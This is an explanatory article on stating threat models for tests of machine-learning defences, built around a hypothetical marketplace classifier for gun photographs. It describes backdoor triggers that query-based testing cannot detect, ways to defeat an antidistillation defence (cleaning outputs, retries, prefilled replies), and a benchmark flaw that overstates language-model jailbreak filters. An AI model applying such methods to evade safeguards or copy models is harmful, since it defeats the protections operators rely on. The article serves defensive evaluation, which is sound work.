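If ε is 0.001, the tester needs 1,000 photographs on average to see the problem. She needs about 3,000 for a 95% chance of seeing it and about 4,600 for a 99% chance. Sellers who hear about the cloth will use it every time, so a classifier that fails on one photograph in a thousand during testing could fail on almost all of theirs.

A tester who sees no tartan can't distinguish this classifier from one without the flaw. Let δ be the share of pictures in actual use that trigger the flaw, and L the difference in average loss between pictures that trigger it and pictures that don't. Srivastava proves that any method of estimating the loss in use from m random tests will be wrong, on average, by at least

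$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

for one of the two classifiers. With 100 test photographs, ε = 0.001 and δ = L = 1, that is about 0.23, or 23 percentage points.

A good tester uses earlier answers to choose the next photograph. If a tartan scarf in the background slightly raised a gun's chance of approval, she could follow that clue to the cloth. Srivastava's second result covers such testers, but it assumes that the triggers are scattered so randomly that no answer helps them choose the next query. Each query then has the same small chance of finding a trigger. The guaranteed error is also very small, at most 0.00025 for ε = 0.001, because in this construction the triggers are on average as rare in actual use as in testing.

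To show that even a clever tester can miss a large gap, the paper needs a stronger assumption from cryptography. The trigger has to work like a lock. Someone in the outside world has the key, and the tester has no practical way to make one. These are worst cases, and Srivastava doesn't claim that ordinary models behave this way. The results rule out a general guarantee from queries alone, but a careful tester may still find most of the flaws in a particular system.

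Inside access helps only if the tester has a probe, a way of reading the model's internal state that detects the trigger better than guessing. Srivastava gives a formula for the number of samples the tester would then need, but it relies on a correction for the probe's mistakes that is generally wrong when triggers are rare. If the probe is right 90% of the time, a tenth of inputs contain the trigger, and the loss is 1 on those inputs and 0 on the rest, the corrected estimate of the loss on triggered inputs would be about 0.56 instead of 1, however many samples the tester collected.

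## What a threat model should state

Most published tests assume an attacker with more access than a seller who has only an upload form, but less than a tester who has the classifier's parameters. The usual labels, such as "black-box", are a poor guide to how much access the attacker has.

### Four attackers called "black-box"

Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, tested a defence that compresses each image and reconstructs it before classification, which may remove the attacker's alteration. Their black-box attacker doesn't know that the defence exists, but she can compute the gradients of the classifier behind it. Nasr and colleagues assume almost the opposite. Their black-box attacker knows the system's design and can query it, but has no gradients. Two other definitions differ from both:

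| Source | Knows about the defence | Has the classifier's gradients | Can query the defended system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes |
| Räber and colleagues | No | Yes | No |
| *Divided We Fall* | No | No | Yes |
| NIST | Little or nothing | No | Sometimes |

Nasr's attacker and Räber's each have an advantage the other lacks, so neither is simply stronger, and a low success rate for one does not limit how often the other could succeed. Räber's attacker designs her alterations for the classifier without compression and never learns that compression undoes them, whereas Nasr's attacker would see them fail and try something else.

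Räber and colleagues also ran attacks designed for the compression step. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, a standard ImageNet classifier had 0.24% accuracy when images went through ordinary JPEG compression, and 21.18% when they went through a neural network that compresses images and fills in realistic detail. A buyer would want these figures, but a maker could report only the weaker test and correctly call it "black-box" by Räber's definition.

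The terms "white-box" and "grey-box" are also used inconsistently. An attacker who has all the parameters but not the training data is white-box under Nasr and colleagues' definition, which doesn't mention training data, but grey-box under NIST's. NIST also counts knowledge of the defence as part of white-box access, although an attacker with no parameters may know a good deal about the defence.

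### What the proposals ask for

Athalye and colleagues complained in 2018 that papers were "often overloading the same word". They didn't define the words again, but listed what a defence's maker might reveal or withhold:

- the model's architecture and its parameters
- the training algorithm and the training data
- the random values that the defence draws, or only their distribution
- if the parameters are secret, whether the attacker may query the model, and whether she gets scores or only the top label

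They think a compelling threat model should give the attacker at least the architecture, the training algorithm and query access. Their example of a complete claim is 90% accuracy against changes of up to 0.031 per colour value when the attacker has full white-box access. This is much easier to test than the marketplace's sentence, but it doesn't name the set of images or the attacker's goal, and it relies on the label "white-box" to describe the attacker's access.

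In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) started from attacks instead of defences. They sorted 164 black-box attacks, mostly on image classifiers, by whether the attacker can query the target before she submits her final image; whether she gets a label, scores for the few most likely classes, or scores for all classes; how closely her own data resembles the target's training data; and whether she has enough of it to train a useful model. They also note whether she can download a ready-made model, which lets her benefit from data she has never seen.

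The answers give 24 combinations, and Suya and colleagues found no published attack for half of them. These include cases where the attacker has plenty of data that only roughly resembles the target's, which they consider perhaps the most relevant in practice. Only one team had designed an attack for services that return scores for the most likely classes, although many commercial services do this. Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack to that setting, but it still mostly did worse than an attack that used only the labels. A tester who runs only the attacks designed for one level of access may therefore miss a better attack designed for a lower level.

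*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out NIST's taxonomy of attacks, which covers much more than adversarial examples. It classifies attacks by whether they happen during training or afterwards, and by whether the attacker wants to disrupt the service, cause errors or extract private information. It also lists six capabilities an attacker might have, such as control over training data, access to source code and the ability to send queries. Working through these categories can reveal attacks that a maker hasn't considered. If the marketplace retrains its classifier on sellers' uploads, for example, the sellers control part of its training data.

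The newest of the four proposals, by Libon and colleagues, describes an attacker by (Q, D, P). Q is her query budget. The data budget D is the number of different inputs she can send. The interface profile P lists the input channels, processing steps and output channels through which she interacts with the system. The proposal does not count anything she does on her own computers.

| Field | Athalye and colleagues | Suya and colleagues | NIST | Libon and colleagues |
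|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | Not listed | Not in the four questions | Yes | Always copying a model |
| Knowledge of the defence | Yes | No | Within "white-box" | No |
| What a query returns | Yes | Yes | Labels or scores | Yes |
| Processing between model and user | No | No | No | Yes |
| Number of queries | No | Only none or some | No | Yes |
| Attacker's own data | Training data | Similarity and amount | Training data | Number of inputs |
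| Replacing a leaked secret | No | No | No | No |

Libon and colleagues write that their three fields fully specify a threat model, but none records what the attacker knows about the defence. Suya's questions put an attacker with ten queries in the same group as one with a million. Each list suits the problem it was made for, but none would be enough for the marketplace.

*SoK* (2026), a study of attacks that extract private data from AI systems' explanations of their outputs, asks evaluators to name any leaks that a defence leaves open and to state whether the person sending the requests is the attacker or someone the attacker is using. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that a user who can only type prompts is very different from one who can plant a document for the model to read, even if both are "black-box".

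*Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), comes with a short template for developers. The institute recommends that developers begin by stating what requirements their safeguards are supposed to meet. Without those requirements, a tester can't decide what counts as a failure.

### One defence under several threat models

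Distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's answers. Competitors can use it to copy a model, but companies also use it to make small, cheap versions of their own models. Libon and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling, a defence that alters the teacher's answers to make them poor training material.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each possible next token y a probability p(y) and draws one at random. With the defence, it draws from a different distribution:

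$$\tilde p(y)\ \propto\ \exp\left(\frac{\log p(y)}{\tau}+\lambda\,\Delta(y)\right)$$

τ controls how random the ordinary draw is. Δ(y) estimates how much training on y would harm a student. The defence gets this estimate from a small stand-in student. λ sets the strength of the defence, which does nothing at λ = 0. A larger λ harms the student more but also gives paying customers worse answers.

The experiment used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The attacker had 70% of them, so D = 5,231. Libon and colleagues concentrated on five strengths of the defence at which the teacher still solved at least 70% of the problems. The defence's makers had assumed the attacker would send each problem once and train on whatever came back, so Q = D. Under that assumption the defence looked good. When it lowered the teacher's accuracy by about 20%, it lowered the student's by about 40%, and the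 student did worse than if it had never seen the teacher's answers.

Libon and colleagues' first change was to clean the answers before training. The defence tends to produce long runs of repeated text, which are easy to find and delete. Deleting them takes no extra requests and no knowledge of the defence, so the original attacker could have done it. At all five strengths, cleaning alone made the student better than it had been before training on the teacher's answers. The original evaluation had therefore overstated the defence's effect even against the assumed attacker.

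Next, they let the attacker send more requests and retry the problems the teacher had got wrong. With 10,462 requests, twice the number of problems, the defence had almost no effect at its three weakest settings. The student was nearly as accurate as one trained on a teacher without the defence. Retrying within the original budget had made little difference, because each retry meant leaving out another problem.

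Retrying works only if the attacker can recognise a wrong answer. GSM8K comes with the correct answers, but a competitor who wants to copy a model's essay writing has no correct answers to check against. The result for larger query budgets may therefore understate how well the defence works on open-ended tasks.

Libon and colleagues also suggest a way to choose a realistic query budget. Honest customers get the altered answers too, and they will retry when an answer is wrong. If they need r requests on average for a correct answer, the attacker should be allowed at least

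$$Q=rD$$

With r = 1.5, that is about 7,850 requests. A stronger defence makes customers retry more often, so the attacker should be allowed a larger budget too. At the strongest of the five settings, this budget let the student recover almost all of its lost performance. The team estimated this result from the budgets they had tested rather than measuring it directly. They also left out problems that the teacher failed to solve in 16 tries, so the true r is higher than their figure.

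The last change, to the interface, let the attacker write the beginning of the model's reply for the model to continue, as some services allow. This raised the student's accuracy by about 5 percentage points at every query budget. With the larger budgets, the student recovered almost completely at all five strengths of the defence. Most of the defence's damage occurs where the teacher's next-token predictions are uncertain, and a fixed beginning reduces that uncertainty.

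DeepSeek offers this feature, but Anthropic removed it from Claude starting with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The same defence could therefore protect one company's model better than the other's because of a setting that neither company considers part of the defence.

The experiment covers one defence, one kind of task and a few small models, and the team wasn't looking for the strongest possible attack. With the strongest version of the defence they tried, well outside the five main settings, extra requests hardly helped the attacker, but the teacher was also much less useful to customers.

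The 5 points and the factor of two therefore won't carry over to image classifiers, but the problem does. The defence was the same in every comparison, but the verdict on it changed from strong to nearly useless as the attacker got more requests and another input channel. A seller's chance of fooling a classifier also depends on how many tries she gets, what she can send and what comes back. Suya and colleagues point out a more direct connection, which is that better methods of copying models would give attackers better surrogates.

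### Rules for a fair test

Carlini and colleagues insist that an attack must stay within the stated threat model to count as a break. The attack should also use everything the threat model allows. A test that doesn't clean the outputs when the attacker could do so freely, or that stops after a tenth of the permitted queries, doesn't show what an attacker could do within the threat model.

Developers of a defence sometimes exclude an attack because they think it would take too much computation. One defence that Athalye and colleagues examined randomly resizes each image and adds a border of random width. Its developers reported 32.8% accuracy against an attack that allowed for a small set of fixed patterns. They dismissed an attack over many more patterns as "computationally impossible", but Athalye and colleagues ran one and reduced accuracy to 0%.

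If a defence relies on attacks needing a lot of computation, its maker should state how much. Nasr and colleagues accept that some security depends on computational difficulty, as in cryptography, but they don't accept that argument for a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can beat in a day.

An attack's step count is a poor measure of its computing time. Suya and colleagues compared two attacks that use surrogates. After 100 steps, one looked slightly worse than the other, but it ran nearly twice as fast and did better when both had the same amount of time. Its success rate was below 20% at the customary 40 steps and rose to nearly 80% when it ran longer. They recommend running attacks until the success rate stops rising and comparing them by computing time.

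Claims that a new attack beats an old one need the same care. ODS-RGF needed 1,242 queries on average, compared with 2,317 for Square Attack, but only ODS-RGF had access to four surrogate models. Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same surrogates. They first built adversarial examples on the surrogates, then ran Square Attack only on the images that didn't already fool the target. The average fell to 117 queries. A developer who tested a defence against ODS-RGF because it seemed stronger would therefore have chosen the weaker attack for an adversary with surrogates.

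A maker should report results for several kinds of attacker, as Libon and colleagues recommend for any paper whose main contribution is a defence. Testing every combination isn't possible, since nine fields with only three options each would give 19,683. A few well-chosen combinations are enough if they differ in one respect at a time. If the attacker gets scores and 10,000 queries in one test but labels and 100 queries in another, readers can't tell which difference affected the results.

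Any change to the interface or the defence calls for a new test. An extra input or output can undo a defence even if the defence itself is unchanged. Athalye and colleagues compare the final adaptive attack to the test data used to measure a finished model. If a designer sees the result and then modifies the defence, the modified version needs a new attack designed for it. *Towards Safe World Models* recommends that evaluators fix and state the defence's configuration, the model version, the query budget and what the attacker could observe. It classes any test of one fixed alteration against one fixed defence as non-adaptive, and therefore as no evidence about an attacker who can keep trying.

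### What the defence may read

An evaluation can also be unfair to the attacker by giving the defence information that it wouldn't have in use. Zhang and colleagues found this in tests of language-model safeguards that used disguised harmful requests. A deployed filter would receive only the disguised request, but a benchmark often stores the plain version beside it, and testing software can easily pass that version to the filter instead.

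They measured the effect with WildGuard, a filter that reads text, in front of two different models. Each test used 100 requests:

| What the filter read | Blocked by the filter | Refused by the model | Filter's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless placeholder text, with the request in an image | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
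| The plain request behind it | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

An attacker can bring about either of the first two situations, but the third can happen only in a test. Reading the plain request cut the attack success rate from between 25% and 48% to 1%, with the same filter, models and attacks.

The size of the error depends on how a defence works. Another defence, ECSO, checks the model's answer and, if it seems harmful, has the model answer again from a written description of the image. In the most extreme case, ECSO appeared to lower the attack success rate by 63 points when it could read the plain request, but with only the disguised request the reduction was 3 points, too small to distinguish from chance. The team had expected the plain text to help the check for harm most. When they gave the plain text to one step at a time, nearly all the improvement came from the step that writes the new answer.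 The model was answering a different question from the one the attacker had sent, and the defence was no better at detecting attacks.

A third defence rewords each request in several ways and takes a majority vote on the answers. It cut one attack's success rate from 57% to 2% in both kinds of test, because the rewording protects the model even if the defence can't read the hidden request.

Some of the comparisons used data from different days, and the models' behaviour may have shifted in between. When Zhang and colleagues repeated four of the comparisons within one period, plain text still made the defence look better by 23 to 49 points. They also inspected the code of four other testing programs and a popular benchmark. The software's design made the mistake easy to make, but they didn't find any other published result that the mistake had inflated.

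The marketplace's testers could make a similar mistake. On the live site, the second filter gets the altered photograph after resizing. If the testing software instead gave it the seller's original photograph, the filter would catch guns that it misses on the live site, and the maker would report too high a success rate.

### A template

The template below combines these proposals with items that address problems other studies have found with secrets, repeated attempts and accounts. It is new, and no standards body has adopted it. The right-hand column gives an example for the upload service, with invented details.

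| Field | What to state | The upload service |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Which error counts as a success, and who checks it | A gun photograph appears on the site, and two out of three reviewers can still recognise the gun |
| Allowed changes | How large a change, by what measure and at what point; anything else the attacker can alter | Each colour value by up to 8/255, measured before resizing. Uploads don't enter the training data |
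| Known parts | What the attacker knows about the model and the defence, and what data and models she has | The design of the service, including both filters and the monitor; the training method; similar public photographs; any downloadable model. She doesn't have the parameters |
| Secrets and their replacement | What is secret, whether she can work it out, and how long a new secret takes | The resizing method. She may try to work it out. Replacing it means retraining, which takes three weeks |
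| Visible signals | Everything that comes back, including timing and error messages | "Accepted" or one standard refusal. Both filters run on every upload, so timing doesn't show which one refused it |
| Budgets | Queries, time and restarts | 500 uploads per photograph, including restarts, over 90 days. Another 1,000 uploads, once, to study the service |
| Accounts | How many she has, and what makes the service close one | Ten per photograph and fifty for the initial study. An account closes after 20 refusals or one flag from the monitor, which clears its store every 30 days |
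| Attacker effort | Skill, preparation and computing, and when the testers stopped | Two specialists spent ten days designing an attack for this service. They ran it until more computing no longer helped |
| Expiry | The version and date of the test, and what would make the result invalid | Version 3.2, tested on 1 December 2026. Valid for six months, or until the resizing method leaks or any component, signal or account rule changes |

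Some of these fields affect each other. With ten accounts and a limit of 20 refusals per account, the site can refuse at most 200 of the seller's 500 uploads. If the maker later starts warning sellers before closing an account, the warning is a new visible signal, and the test no longer applies.

The goal should reflect the harm the maker is worried about. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* notes that an attack that often works on an isolated chatbot may be less dangerous than one that occasionally works on an assistant with access to a company's email and private documents. Likewise, the marketplace has more reason to worry about one working gun advertisement than a dozen blurred pictures that no buyer would recognise.

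With the template filled in, the maker can replace "black-box attacks succeed 2% of the time" with this:

> We tested version 3.2 on 1 December 2026 with 200 randomly chosen gun photographs, all of which the service refused when unaltered. Testers with a seller's access got 34 of them (17%) onto the site with the gun still recognisable. They first studied the service using 1,000 uploads. For each photograph, they could then use up to 500 uploads and ten accounts, and change each colour value by up to 8/255. They knew the service's design but not its parameters, and they didn't initially know its resizing method. Each component received only what it would receive on the live site.

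The maker would publish the completed template with this statement, along with results for other attackers on the same 200 photographs:

| Attacker | Photographs that got through | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prepares each picture on a surrogate and uploads it once | 4 | 2% |
| Has the access described in the template | 34 | 17% |
| Has the same access and knows the resizing method from the start | 37 | 18.5% |
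| Knows everything, including the parameters | 168 | 84% |

The original 2% is the success rate for a seller who uploads each picture once and learns nothing from the result. Her 4 successes out of 200 are compatible with a true rate of about 0.5% to 5%. For the seller in the template, the range is about 12% to 23%.

Telling that seller the resizing method gained her only three photographs, which could be chance. She had enough uploads to work it out, so the maker shouldn't rely on keeping it secret. The much larger gap between 17% and 84% depends on sellers not having the parameters and on the limits on uploads and accounts. If replacement accounts become cheap, or an employee leaks the model, the service could lose much of its protection even if the classifier stays the same.

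A maker can fill in every field of the template and still choose an attacker who is too weak, but the completed template makes that choice visible. If the maker had allowed one upload per seller, a customer could ask why a real seller would stop there. Publishing the exact limits can also help attackers, because a seller who knows they will get at most twenty refusals can plan around that limit. The maker could give the precise account rules to an independent tester and publish approximate ones, as long as nobody relies on sellers failing to discover the exact ones.

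Critics would also know that they could prove the maker wrong by getting 80 out of 200 similar photographs through version 3.2 within the stated limits.
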